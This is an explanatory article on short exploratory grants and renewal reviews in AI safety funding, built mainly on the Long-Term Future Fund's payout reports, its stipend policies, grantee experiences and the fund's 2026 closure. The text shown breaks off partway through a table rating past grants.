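# Short exploratory grants with a review before renewal in AI safety funding

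## How short grants and renewals worked at the Long-Term Future Fund

A short exploratory grant pays one person for about three to six months of research or study, partly so that the funder and the person can find out whether the work suits the person. If the person wants more money, they ask for a renewal, and the funder reviews what the first grant produced before deciding. Funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have often paid newcomers this way. Many of those newcomers are independent researchers, who live on grants and don't work for a laboratory, university or nonprofit.

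The best public record of the practice comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that made many small grants from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in 2026. The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking project that grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The fund could support anything that might improve the far future, including work on pandemics and forecasting, but in its later years most of the money went to AI risk. Its managers published payout reports, which list the grants for a period and explain some of them. The explanations are often unusually frank, and they show what a manager expected from a first grant and wanted to see before a second.

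### From application to stipend

A handful of fund managers assessed the applications, most of them alongside other jobs. The fund deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. New managers started on trial. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, and Asya Bergal, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, each worked through one grant round before the fund confirmed them in 2020. In the fund's *September 2020* report, the managers said they concentrated on individuals and small projects because private donors cannot easily pay a researcher directly and large funders were less active in small grants.

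The fund initially made grants in rounds. For the first round of 2019, it took applications for about a month, then reopened for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The managers voted independently, discussed the results and recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report (2019). The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that then housed EA Funds, still had to check that each grant fitted its charitable objectives and was practical to pay. The manager most in favour of a grant usually wrote up the reasons for it. Oliver Habryka, a manager who also worked on the online forum LessWrong, added that grantees had to spend the money on their project "in some fashion" and within CEA's legal limits, but did not have to follow his own hopes for the grant.

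By the payout report *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), the fund had replaced its rounds with rolling applications and made public write-ups optional for grantees. In the payout report *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023. The median response time was 29 days over the sixteen months from January 2022. The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or half of those that passed a quick first screening.

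Applicants for a stipend first proposed a budget. The manager in charge compared the request with what the applicant could earn for similar work in industry in the same location. A common target was about 70% of that figure, especially for people without a track record. At 70%, someone who could earn $120,000 a year would have a target of $84,000, or $42,000 for six months. If the request was close to the target, the manager usually left it unchanged; otherwise, the manager was more willing to lower it than to raise it. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount. The grant did not include health insurance, an office or operational support, and the managers generally expected grantees to work full time.

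### Renewals, tranches and check-ins

A person who wanted to continue after a short grant normally had to apply again, and according to the managers' write-ups, that was when the serious review took place. The April 2019 write-up describes a $30,000 grant to Tegan McCaslin for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. Habryka had read a little of her work and found it promising, but he said he recommended the grant for a different reason, which was to give her time to find a good role in the field. If she asked in six months for more money to do solo research, he would want to spend "significantly more time reading her output and talking with her", and to learn how she had chosen her questions and precisely how they bore on forecasting technical progress in AI.

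That kind of review did happen, but under another manager and after a second grant. The first grant had rested largely on trust in McCaslin. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report, Daniel Eth, a temporary "guest" manager, supported a third grant of $80,401 mainly because of what the first two had produced: a report comparing the brains of primates and birds, and a draft comparing biological evolution with deep learning. Eth had read the report and skimmed the draft. He thought the questions were important and neglected and the methods mostly reasonable, and he saw the small number of data points as the main weakness. He also asked whether independent research was the right setting for her, since it offers little feedback and its results can go unread, and he suggested that she share more unfinished work.

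Habryka set a stricter condition for renewing a $20,000 grant to Lauren Lee in the same April 2019 round. He thought he was unlikely to recommend another six months of funding without "a relatively exciting new research project/direction", and he would want a much stronger sense that her projects were producing a lot of value before funding her again.

Statements like these described what one manager intended to look for, and they did not bind the fund. In April 2019 Habryka also wrote that he wanted to engage a fair bit more with the organisers of AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers try out research in teams, before renewing its grant. He expected at least six months to pass. The organisers applied again in the next round, he ran out of time to talk with them, and the fund gave them $41,000 anyway. Habryka admitted this in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report (2019),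 where he also said he had discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on concerned a different event. The camp is an organisation, but the same busy managers also handled grants to individuals, so probably not every planned review of an individual took place as written.

Expectations could also rise from one renewal to the next. Joe Collman, an independent researcher studying how debate between AI systems might help people supervise them, received $10,000 in 2019, $25,000 in 2020 and $35,000 in 2021. Gleave supported the second grant after good feedback and a new collaboration with a researcher at OpenAI. He hesitated over the third because there was little tangible output. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was high-risk, but warned that concrete output would count for more at any future renewal.

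None of these people had a second payment approved in advance. In a tranched grant, the funder approves the whole award at the start and releases the later part after a check on progress. Formal tranches were rare at the LTFF. The clear case in the payout reports of 2019 to 2021 is a grant to Josh Jacobson, who asked for $106,000 to spend a year researching practical ways to protect people working on long-term problems and make them more productive. He was to receive $53,000 at first and another $53,000 after six months if his progress report was satisfactory. A committee for an outside entrepreneurship fellowship, not the LTFF's managers, chose this arrangement because the request was fairly large and nobody yet knew whether the project would work. The committee had members from four funders, and the LTFF covered half of each installment.

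Some other grants resemble tranches but are not. In 2019, Habryka recommended $70,000 of the $150,000 requested for the forecasting platform Metaculus and said he could imagine full funding if the project found a capable full-time leader. It found one, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* report (2020) includes a further $65,000, but that was a new decision, and the fund had not set the money aside. The "up to" sums in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* report (2020) were not tranches either. Richard Ngo, for instance, could receive up to $150,000 for a doctorate and agreed to return part of it if other funders supported him, regardless of his progress.

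Informal check-ins were more common, and the managers often left them to other people. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel received $30,000 in 2019 for about a year and a half of mathematical work on AI safety. He was to report regularly to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on the same problems, and get their feedback. In 2021 Bergal asked Max Daniel, who knew the field of existential risk well, to check in regularly with the team running a large forecasting tournament. Payment did not depend on the check-ins in either case, but they could still affect a later renewal because managers could ask the people involved how the work had gone.

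### How long the grants ran

The write-ups cover a minority of grants, and managers chose which ones to write about, so they are a poor guide to how common short grants were. The table at the end of the April 2023 report is a better guide. It has 261 rows, while the fund paid 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Most of the difference is due to 52 grantees who asked to be left out of public reporting.

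This count classifies each grant by the literal wording of its one-line summary in the table. A grant counts as going to an individual if it paid for one person's own work, study or living costs, whether or not the table names them. Grants for teams, organisations, events or hired assistants do not count. A range such as "3-4 month" goes in the three-to-six-month group, as does part-time work over that period. A grant whose summary gives no duration goes under "no length", even if the amount suggests one.

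| Length in the summary | All rows | Grants to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | 57 | 54 |
| A year or more | 32 | 25 |
| No length | 155 | about 122 |
| Any other length | 17 | not counted separately |

Among individuals whose summary gave a length, three to six months was about twice as common as a year or more. This only partly supports the picture of the LTFF as a funder of short grants, because more than half of the grants to individuals had no stated length. Some of these paid for laptops, conference trips or tuition fees, for which a length hardly makes sense, but others were stipends that must have covered some period. For example, Solomon Sia's grant to work on the regulation of prediction markets has no length in the table, but the longer write-up in the same report gives six months. The true number of short grants is therefore probably higher than 54, and the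 number of long grants is probably also higher than the count in the table.

Not every three-month or six-month grant was a trial. Several let people continue projects they had begun at SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and others filled a gap before a job or a course. It is seldom clear from the summaries whether the manager chose a short period to learn about the person, which is the usual argument for keeping a first grant short, or paid for the period requested. In one 2019 case it was the applicant, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, who proposed three months as "just an initial test" of writing fiction about existential risk, and Habryka welcomed the short term.

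### Three people through successive grants

Successive grants to the same person show what a renewal could change. Amrita Nair and Max Kaufmann were early in their careers in alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Alex Turner was a third-year doctoral student in computer science when the fund first paid him.

| Person | Date | Amount | Purpose |
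|---|---|---|---|
| Amrita Nair | July 2022 | $1,000 | Three months of study to test fit for technical AI safety |
| | February 2023 | $5,000 | Three months of study while working on an experiment proposed by the researcher Evan Hubinger |
| Max Kaufmann | April 2022 | $7,000 | Technical alignment research, no length given |
| | November 2022 | $20,000 | Four months, during a year of research to test fit |
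| | March 2023 | $45,000 | Nine months of work with the researcher Owain Evans and others |
| Alex Turner | April 2019 | $30,000 | Thesis research; the application was for one or more trimesters |
| | January 2020 | $30,000 | Living costs and tuition during the doctorate |
| | 2021 | $30,000 | Research on avoiding side effects of AI systems |
| | 2022 | $31,500 | Twelve-month supplement to a research fellowship |
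| | March 2023 | $115,411 | A project for a team of five, led by Turner |
| | April 2023 | $220,000 | Full-time stipend for a year |

Nair's second grant was as long as her first but paid five times as much, and it tied her study to a specific experiment. Kaufmann's grants got longer, and his second and third both averaged $5,000 a month. He still needed three funding decisions in eleven months, and the second covered only four months of the year he had planned.

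Turner's sequence of grants took four years. In 2019 Habryka thought Turner's topic, ways of measuring and limiting an AI system's impact on its surroundings, was very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems. He recommended the grant because he admired how Turner taught himself the field and sought criticism early, and because other researchers he trusted were excited about the work. By January 2020 he had followed Turner's output closely and was "substantially more open" to the topic. In 2023 he was still not excited about the directions Turner kept choosing, yet he ranked the grants to Turner "among the best grants the LTFF has made in recent years". At least in this case, review before renewal let a sceptical manager change his mind about a person without first being persuaded by the research agenda. But Turner already had a doctoral place and a record of public writing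 when he first applied, and the year-long stipend came only after five earlier grants, so the sequence is weak evidence of how fast the fund could recognise someone with neither.

These are also people whom the fund chose to pay again. The payout reports list only approved grants, so readers can't tell someone who was refused a renewal from someone who took a job and never applied, and they can't calculate a renewal rate.

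### The closure in 2026

In the 2026 announcement, a fund manager explained why the team was stepping back, while noting that colleagues might disagree with parts of the account. The LTFF had started when few others made grants in AI safety. Since then, other funders had set up large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, and billions of dollars from employees of AI companies were on the way. The manager did not think the main thing missing was more time spent evaluating applications. Small grants need dedicated staff, but full-time grantmakers tend to lose touch with the work they are judging, and the part-time managers had found other projects that seemed more valuable to them. The difficulty of paying individuals, which had given the LTFF its niche, was also one of the reasons for stepping back. Such grants could be legally complex for CEA, and over time the manager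 had begun to shape what he or she would consider around CEA's constraints.

The managers chose not to hand the fund's name to a new team because they thought its track record came mostly from particular people's judgement. They decided that about three-quarters of the remaining money, or $2.8 million, would go to existing applicants and other projects within the fund's old scope, with the LTFF's managers making the final decisions. Much of that would pass through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Habryka on which several funders assess a shared pool of applications. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, would help start the Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds. That fund, under Lowe Lundin, takes applications at any time and can make small grants to individuals. Some of the LTFF's managers planned to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the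 AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

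## The case for paying for a few months first

In a public question session that the Long-Term Future Fund held in December 2020, someone asked why so few independent researchers seemed to receive a second or third grant, and worried that people would go back to safer work in universities and established organisations. Adam Gleave, answering for the grantmakers, said they were happy to renew a grant if the person had made strong progress and working independently was still the best option. But he didn't expect most grants to individuals to lead to a renewal, because most paid for a career change or a one-off project. He added that the bar for a renewal tended to be higher than for a first grant.

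He attributed the higher bar to "hits-based giving", an approach in which a funder accepts many failures because a few large successes can make up for them. A manager who works this way will fund a project that will probably fail, but has no reason to fund it again once it has clearly failed. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes the same approach. When EA Funds announced the new fund in August 2026, it told donors to expect little or nothing from most grants.

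### Taking chances that employers avoid

Gleave thought employers were "quite rightly" averse to risk, because firing someone tends to harm morale, and internships and probation periods take up a lot of supervisors' time. They therefore often pass over applicants who might be excellent but might also turn out badly. The fund could pay such a person to work alone for a while. If the work went well, the person would have a portfolio to show employers, and if not, the grant would end.

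He also described some grants as a "bridge" for people who didn't quite meet the hiring bar but probably would within a few years. Rejection had become a poor guide to ability because of competition. Gleave often saw extremely talented people rejected from AI PhD programs who he was sure would have been admitted a few years earlier. Asya Bergal agreed that entry-level jobs in AI safety were very competitive, and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work.

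Gleave didn't want a large share of researchers to stay independent for long, because he thought organisations offered huge advantages in structure and mentorship. On that view, a grantee who found a good job after six months and never asked for a renewal was a success. Other managers worried more about bad incentives in established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent work.

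The managers were still making this argument four years later. In December 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* reported that more than two-thirds of each cohort at the mentoring programme MATS usually applied to the fund. A grant let them do useful research and build a track record while they looked for jobs. By then the fund was making fewer grants to people just starting out, partly because courses and mentoring programmes had taken over some of that work.

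Some grantees seem to have followed this path. In *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (2024), a fund manager wrote that they believed Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to study sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features inside neural networks. Anthropic might have hired them even without the grants.

### What a first grant buys

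Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average score passed a threshold, which moved with the money available. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the threshold had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5 but had risen to 2.9 by August 2023. The post also describes a common kind of application near the threshold, in which a recent graduate of a strong university wants to do independent research, shows some commitment and above-average ability but nothing exceptional, and proposes a project that the managers don't find very compelling.

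A short exploratory grant can make sense even when the funder isn't excited about the research. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), a fund manager other than Zhang explained that for many people on these grants, the expected benefit came mainly from the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, and less from the work they did on the initial grant.

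That manager roughly estimated how much a surprisingly good researcher could be worth. A researcher only just worth funding cost about $100,000 a year, and work at that level might be worth $1 million to $2 million in donations made in 2028. A decent number of people might be worth ten times as much, and a rare few a hundred times. The manager was writing quickly and warned that colleagues might disagree, but even one researcher at the tenfold level would make up for many six-month grants that led nowhere.

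This helps explain why a renewal would face a higher bar. The first grant buys some research and a chance of discovering an exceptional researcher. If six months produce only ordinary work, that chance has shrunk, and the case for another grant rests more on the research itself.

The August 2023 post describes two fictional applications, blended from real ones, that fit this reasoning. With only about $1 million to spend over six months, the fund might pay $7,500 for a physics doctoral student to spend four months moving into AI safety. It would pay $85,000 for a year of research by a computer science graduate, whose earlier study grant had produced no substantial results, only if it had about $7.5 million. The second grant is also much larger, so the poor results may not be the only reason it ranks lower.

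Thomas Larsen, a guest manager in 2023, wrote in a LessWrong comment that he had the impression the fund was often "pretty excited" about giving people grants of about six months to try alignment research, at 70% of what they could earn in industry. It could then continue to support those who seemed to be doing well. He was encouraging readers to apply and did not promise renewal.

### Why 70% of an industry salary

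The fund usually pays 70% of what an applicant would earn in industry, so someone who could earn $150,000 would get a stipend of $105,000 a year, or $52,500 for six months. Larsen said the discount was "basically to prevent grift". In the April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka said that paying too little would lead many talented people to go into industry, while paying too much would attract people who wanted a grant because they expected less supervision and thought they could get away without much visible progress. He also said that a fixed percentage let applicants work out what to ask for without a long negotiation.

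The discount is most useful when a manager knows little about the applicant, because someone who accepts a pay cut probably wants to do the research. But accepting less is evidence of this only if the applicant could get the better-paid job. For someone who couldn't, $52,500 for six months with little supervision may be the best offer available, so the manager's estimate of industry pay matters a lot.

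The cut is also larger than 30% for a self-employed grantee. Habryka thought self-employed people should generally earn about 20% to 40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and other costs. By that measure, a self-employed person would need $180,000 to $210,000 to match a $150,000 salary, so a $105,000 stipend is a cut of 42% to 50%.

The managers applied the percentage flexibly. Larsen said the fund probably wouldn't pay 70% to someone who could earn $300,000, while someone who could earn $50,000 might reasonably receive that full amount or more. He also considered the person's needs and the quality of the research.

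Doctoral students were a harder case, because 70% of an industry salary is far more than most universities pay them. Zhang said the managers disagreed about what to do. High stipends would break with academic norms and draw attention, but normal ones would pay students less than other grantees even when the students' work was more valuable. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a reader asked why the fund didn't use academic pay as its benchmark. The reply was that professors are partly rewarded with prestige and tenure, while the fund could only offer money.

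### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose four newcomers each cost $50,000 per half-year. One of them is worth continuing to fund, but nobody can tell which one in advance.

Paying all four researchers for a year costs $400,000. Paying them for six months costs $200,000, and renewing the one good researcher for another six brings the total to $250,000. The funder saves $150,000, enough for three more six-month trials.

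The three extra trials would leave no money for further renewals, so it is fairer to compare what the whole $400,000 can fund. With trials, each newcomer costs $62,500 on average, which is $50,000 for the first six months plus a one-in-four chance of another $50,000. The budget then covers 6.4 newcomers, and on average 1.6 of them are good researchers who receive a full year, compared with one if everyone is paid for a year.

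This assumes that the review is always right. If it instead passes a good researcher 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time, the funder renews an average of 1.4 out of four newcomers, 0.8 of them good and 0.6 poor. The cost for the four rises to $270,000, and the saving falls to $130,000, enough for 2.6 more trials. About 43% of renewals now go to poor researchers, and one good researcher in five loses funding.

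| How the funder spends $400,000 | Newcomers funded | Good researchers funded for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| A year for everyone | 4 | 1 |
| Six months, then a perfect review | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Six months, then the imperfect review | 5.9 | 1.2 |

Trials still do better, but their advantage drops from 60% to about 19%. It disappears if the review passes only about 66% of good researchers, with the other numbers unchanged. It also disappears if two-thirds of the newcomers merit continuing, because the funder then saves too little on the others to make up for the good researchers it wrongly rejects. So the case for trials is strongest when most newcomers won't work out and six months is long enough to tell who will.

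The table slightly understates the value of trials, since a good researcher who fails the review has still done six months of work. But it also omits the time people spend writing and reading applications, and it assumes that more newcomers of the same quality are waiting for money. That assumption was at least plausible in 2023, when Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that passed its bar.

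### Room for the next newcomer

A long grant can also shut out people who haven't applied yet. Suppose a funder has $300,000 and promises all of it to one experienced researcher for three years. If a more promising newcomer applies in the second year, the funder has no money left. With one-year grants, the funder could choose between the two.

Habryka raised a similar problem about organisations in the 2020 question session. Supporting three of them at $500,000 a year each would have used almost the whole budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, and he didn't think that was worth giving up its smaller grants. He preferred the fund to work more like an early-stage venture investor, with other funders taking over once an organisation was established.

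The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) seldom had enough money to promise several years of funding. In early July 2023 it held $992,870 in reserves, after spending about $1 million a month that spring. The fund explained that August that it spread donations over a few months but generally not over years. If it received an unexpectedly large sum, it would look for more applications and lower its bar. Its managers thought large foundations and individual donors could invest unspent money better than the fund could, and donors had complained when funds were slow to pay out.

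So the lack of reserves was partly a choice, and the managers said they were open to changing the policy. Money may also be less scarce in future. EA Funds cited an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give. But a large budget this year doesn't guarantee one in three years. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that the wealth of several major AI safety funders depended heavily on how well AI companies do. If those companies lost most of their value, several funders might have to cut back at once.

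Funders sometimes get money back from a long grant before it ends. The LTFF let grantees return money if their plans changed, for instance because they found a job, and some did. But this doesn't help when a grantee wants to continue work that is going badly, which is when the funder most needs a review.

Short grants shut people out too. Someone with children, a mortgage or relatives to support may turn down six months of pay, however good they would be at the research. The funder may never hear from them, so the loss is hard to see. In the worked example, if short terms put off enough good candidates to reduce their share from one in four to one in five, trials with the imperfect review would do slightly worse than paying the original group for a year. This is probably less of a problem with people early in their careers, who tend to have fewer commitments and are more likely to change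 direction. The funder has less to learn from a trial with experienced researchers, and may be more likely to lose them to a secure job.

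## The case against repeated short grants

People who need a steady income may never apply for a short grant, and those who do apply must soon apply again. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, argued in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum in about August 2023 that funders should offer two to five years of funding to people and organisations with substantial track records. He had heard that many of them still applied every year, either because funders had refused them longer grants or because they expected a refusal.

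With longer grants, applicants would write fewer applications and funders would read fewer. Over two years, a researcher would apply once for a single grant, four times for six-month grants, or eight times for three-month grants. People could also plan further ahead. But Carey thought the biggest benefit was career security, which matters more as people get older, especially if they want to raise children. He suspected that grantmakers overlooked it because most of them had more or less permanent jobs.

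Carey also argued that security might cost a funder less than better pay or a nicer office, because some people had applied for years without a refusal and would probably return money they didn't need. Suppose a funder pays a researcher $80,000 a year and is 95% likely to renew. Guaranteeing the second year adds only $4,000 to the funder's expected costs, because it would probably have paid anyway, while a 10% raise would add $8,000 a year. For a newcomer with a one-in-four chance of renewal, though, the same guarantee adds $60,000.

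So the argument is much stronger for proven researchers, and Carey accepted this. He thought single-year funding seemed fine for people early in their careers, who change projects more often and on average need less security. His complaint was mostly about one-year grants, and it applies more strongly to a proven researcher on six-month grants, who faces twice as many funding decisions. His exception for newcomers covered one-year grants, not three-month ones.

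A commenter called Austin replied that the most secure jobs, such as government posts and tenured professorships, seemed to be the least productive. He added that American companies don't usually guarantee work for several years and can dismiss most employees at any time. Another commenter, Larks, thought this overlooked why many people prefer a job with two weeks' notice to a one-year contract. The contract offers 50 more weeks of security on paper, but the job continues unless someone ends it. Carey agreed, and said people are typically angry when an employer asks them to reapply for their own job.

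Frequent reviews may also push people towards work that is easy to explain. A commenter called rime argued that if one project in ten is valuable enough to pursue, one in ten is easy enough to explain to a funder, and the two qualities are unrelated, then only one project in a hundred has both. Rime didn't know how closely they were related in practice, and the loss would be smaller if valuable projects also tended to be easier to explain. But this pressure has arisen in at least one case, when Adam Gleave warned that concrete output would count for more if Joe Collman applied again.

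### What grantees said about living on grants

S.E. Montgomery, who used to be on grants, told Austin that job security was "a huge reason" for moving away from them. Montgomery had often heard the same complaint from other grantees and thought even two-year grants would be a huge improvement.

A researcher called porby misunderstood how much money was available, applied fairly late and was rejected. Porby was in no danger of going hungry but had to pause safety research. Porby could cope with a very uneven income given at least six months' warning. On a six-month grant, that much warning would mean deciding on the renewal before the first grant started.

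Another independent researcher, who had funding for a year or two, thought a first grant was quite easy to get but saw no real plan for what came next, except a job at a big lab. The researcher thought that winning a new grant every year for ten years might be possible but would be very stressful, and that paying for one project at a time ignored how long people take to become good at the work. Someone might need a year of study before a one-year project, and after two years away they might have lost their chance of returning to their old career.

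Other grantees were content. Wagner (2022), in *Grantees*, asked people on grants how they managed their careers and finances. Steven Byrnes, who was living on one-year grants in the United States, replied that each renewal had come well before the previous grant ran out. He had kept his old job until the first grant was final. He thought winning one grant should make the next easier to win, because the grantee has another year of relevant experience and better connections.

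Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager speaking for himself, thought this was overstated for first grants. It can make sense to pay someone to test their fit even if they have only a 20% chance of being amazing. He strongly encouraged people on three-month or one-year grants not to consider them as secure as a normal job unless their grantmaker had explicitly told them so. If a funder renewed only that 20%, four out of five grantees would need another plan.

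How much this matters depends on the person's other options. Ben Williamson, who had received three grants from the LTFF's sister fund for infrastructure projects, thought the skills he gained could make up for the stress of having no stable job, but added that this was easier to say for someone with few responsibilities. Ulrik Horn, a parent of two who was considering a grant, felt a lot of fear about it but decided the fear was irrational because he was more than 90% confident he could find a full-time job within a week or two of a grant ending. Less employable people can't rely on that, and in the United States, as independent contractors, they usually can't claim unemployment insurance either. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, acknowledged in an appendix to the April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues that stipends "often offer less financial security than full-time employment".

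The fullest account from someone on an upskilling grant, which pays for study before research, is largely positive. *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* (Bailey, 2022) describes Jay Bailey's move from software engineering, with little or no experience of machine learning, to a place at the mentoring programme SERI MATS. The next step was harder, according to *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* (Bailey, 2023). Bailey had already arranged six months of funding for interpretability work before realising that this kind of research was a poor fit. Bailey ended up doing engineering tasks for a collaborator, and later got a job on the UK government's AI task force.

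This story gives some support to short grants. Aaron Scher had warned in reply to Carey that longer grants can keep people in work they ought to leave, and two years of interpretability funding might have held Bailey back for longer. But Bailey's rule was to leave the field after failing to get a job and being turned down for funding twice. Under a rule like that, a couple of refusals can end someone's career in AI safety even if funders refused because they were short of money.

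### When to apply for the next grant

Grantees who want to avoid a gap in their income have to apply for the next grant well before the money runs out. Someone on a six-month grant who allows three months for a decision must apply halfway through, with three months of work to show. On a three-month grant, they would have to apply on the first day, before doing any work under the grant.

| Length of grant | Work to show if a decision takes one month | Work to show if it takes three months |
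|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | None |
| 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 24 months | 23 months | 21 months |

The table doesn't include time to find a job after a refusal. One experienced contractor in Wagner's thread thought three months would probably be enough to find new work. If those three months are added, someone on a six-month grant has to apply for renewal on the first day.

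Short grants also hurt the funder, who has less work to judge. A manager who reviews a six-month grant after three months sees only half of the work, and a newcomer may have spent much of that time getting started. In the earlier worked example, trials lost their advantage once the review rejected about a third of the good researchers. An early review will probably reject more good researchers than a late one.

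Three months was too pessimistic for most applicants. With the LTFF's median response time of 29 days, a typical person on a six-month grant could have applied after about five months. But in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023), the fund's outgoing chair, gave a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history, which she warned was very unstable. The mean was so far above the median because a small number of applicants had waited a very long time.

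If nine applicants wait 30 days and a tenth waits 270, the median is 30 days and the mean is 54. No applicant can be sure beforehand that they won't be the tenth. If the tenth applicant applies a month before their grant ends, they will go eight months without income, whereas applying two months earlier than necessary would leave them with two fewer months of work to show. A careful grantee therefore plans for the slow cases, even though they are rare.

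In a 2024 comment under *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, a complaint about the LTFF's sister fund, Carey wrote that the LTFF had taken four months over his application and hadn't responded to emails. Payment can also be slow after a quick decision. Elizabeth, a grantee of another funder, Lightspeed Grants, heard back within a week but still hadn't been paid two months later.

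Bergal apologised to applicants and accepted a fair share of the blame. The fund had received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, while most managers worked on it for three to ten hours a week. Rolling applications had made things worse because managers had to track many separate deadlines. She suggested hiring more managers or a full-time chair, or going back to fixed rounds, but didn't expect to push for a major restructuring before she left.

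A manager in the question session hosted by Zhang said that by September 2023 the median wait was about a month and the average was two months. The manager called this "obviously very bad" and hoped that new guest managers and better processes would help. A critic pointed out that the fund still promised a response within eight weeks on its website, and that the average presumably included many easy decisions.

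In the comments on Carey's post, Zhang said he especially wanted fewer very slow responses. He thought the slowest 1% might be hard to speed up, because some grants raise legal problems or need a new donor, but he hoped to make the slowest 5% or 15% much faster. Elizabeth thought reliability mattered more than speed, and doubted that a fund could offer it when its managers had demanding day jobs. Zhang agreed that reliability was important but said promising an answer by a particular date would be hard.

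The figures had improved by 2024. A manager replying under *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund* reported that, across all of EA Funds, applications from the previous 90 days had a median decision time of 20 days and a mean of 25. People who filled in the feedback form rated the processing time 4.58 out of 5. But Carey objected that averages for applications from the last 30 days leave out anyone who has waited longer than that. The 90-day figures have the same problem with waits of more than three months. He asked for figures on applications at least three months old, including the 95th percentile and the share still without an answer, which a grantee would need to decide when to apply. The manager admitted that a few very slow cases made the experience much worse for grantees in general.

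### When the funder runs short

Even an excellent first grant might not be renewed if the fund had less money by then. In August 2022, Byrnes wrote that a general funding shortage could undermine his reasoning but seemed unlikely in the near future. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and effective altruist projects lost a major source of money.

The LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. A grantee in that group could have done as well as the manager hoped and still have fallen below the bar when they reapplied. In mid-2023, the fund also put about 40% of the grants above the new bar on hold. If all the earlier grantees had reapplied with their old scores and the hold had affected them at the same rate, only about 43% would have received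 money straight away.

Newcomers were particularly exposed to changes in funding. In July 2023, grantmakers were saying in casual conversation that within a month or two they had gone from having too few good projects to having too little money, according to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. Grants for upskilling and training junior people now made "a lot less sense" to them. Someone who had just finished a study grant was therefore asking for more money at a bad time, however well they had studied.

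The shortage also slowed decisions. The manager in Zhang's session said the fund was holding some applications in the hope of more donations and trying to refer them to other funders. An applicant who didn't know this could easily misread the delay.

That happened to AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that helped people enter the field. It ran out of money while waiting for an answer from the LTFF. In the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, JJ, who ran it, wrote that an individual donor could have paid for a year of its work but hesitated because the LTFF hadn't decided. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money, so it must know of some problem. JJ didn't learn that the fund was short of money until a few days after announcing the closure. By then JJ was burnt out and no longer wanted funding, so a faster answer might not have kept the organisation open for long, but a short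 email about the shortage could have reassured the donor.

JJ later argued that certainty matters more than speed, and that an applicant who expects an answer in 90 days and gets it in 85 is better off than one who expects it in 30 and gets it in 35. JJ also knew someone who had worked for a year on a grant and then failed to get it renewed, and thought the experience felt like "I got fired by someone I have never met". After the closure, several people told JJ privately about their bad experiences with funding. Some had received money more than once but had stopped applying, and a few had left their work or the field. At least one had drafted a post but didn't feel comfortable publishing it, so the public complaints may understate the problem.

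Longer grants can't fully protect people from a funding shortage. James Herbert commented on Carey's post that the Centre for Effective Altruism briefly offered two-year renewals to community organisers, but dropped them because it was unsure of its own funding. Still, someone who had two years of money in the bank at the start of 2022 would have got through the worst of the shortage without having to apply for more.

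These accounts all come from before the LTFF closed. When EA Funds launched the fund's successor in August 2026, it acknowledged that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure but less useful job. It said quick and reliable answers were a top priority for the new full-time team, but it warned that responses would be slower in the first few months and didn't commit to a response time. It promised a first report on its performance before the end of the year.

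## What the evidence shows and what other designs offer

Supporters and critics of short grants disagree mainly about whether a few months' work shows who will do well, whether insecurity lowers output or drives good people away, and how much time people lose to reapplying. There is evidence on all three questions, but most of it comes from university science, where even a short grant usually lasts for years.

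### Whether a few months' work shows who will do well

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked what had come of grants that the LTFF had made at least two years earlier, in November 2018 and April 2019. He rated 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He relied mostly on brief searches of Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

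| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
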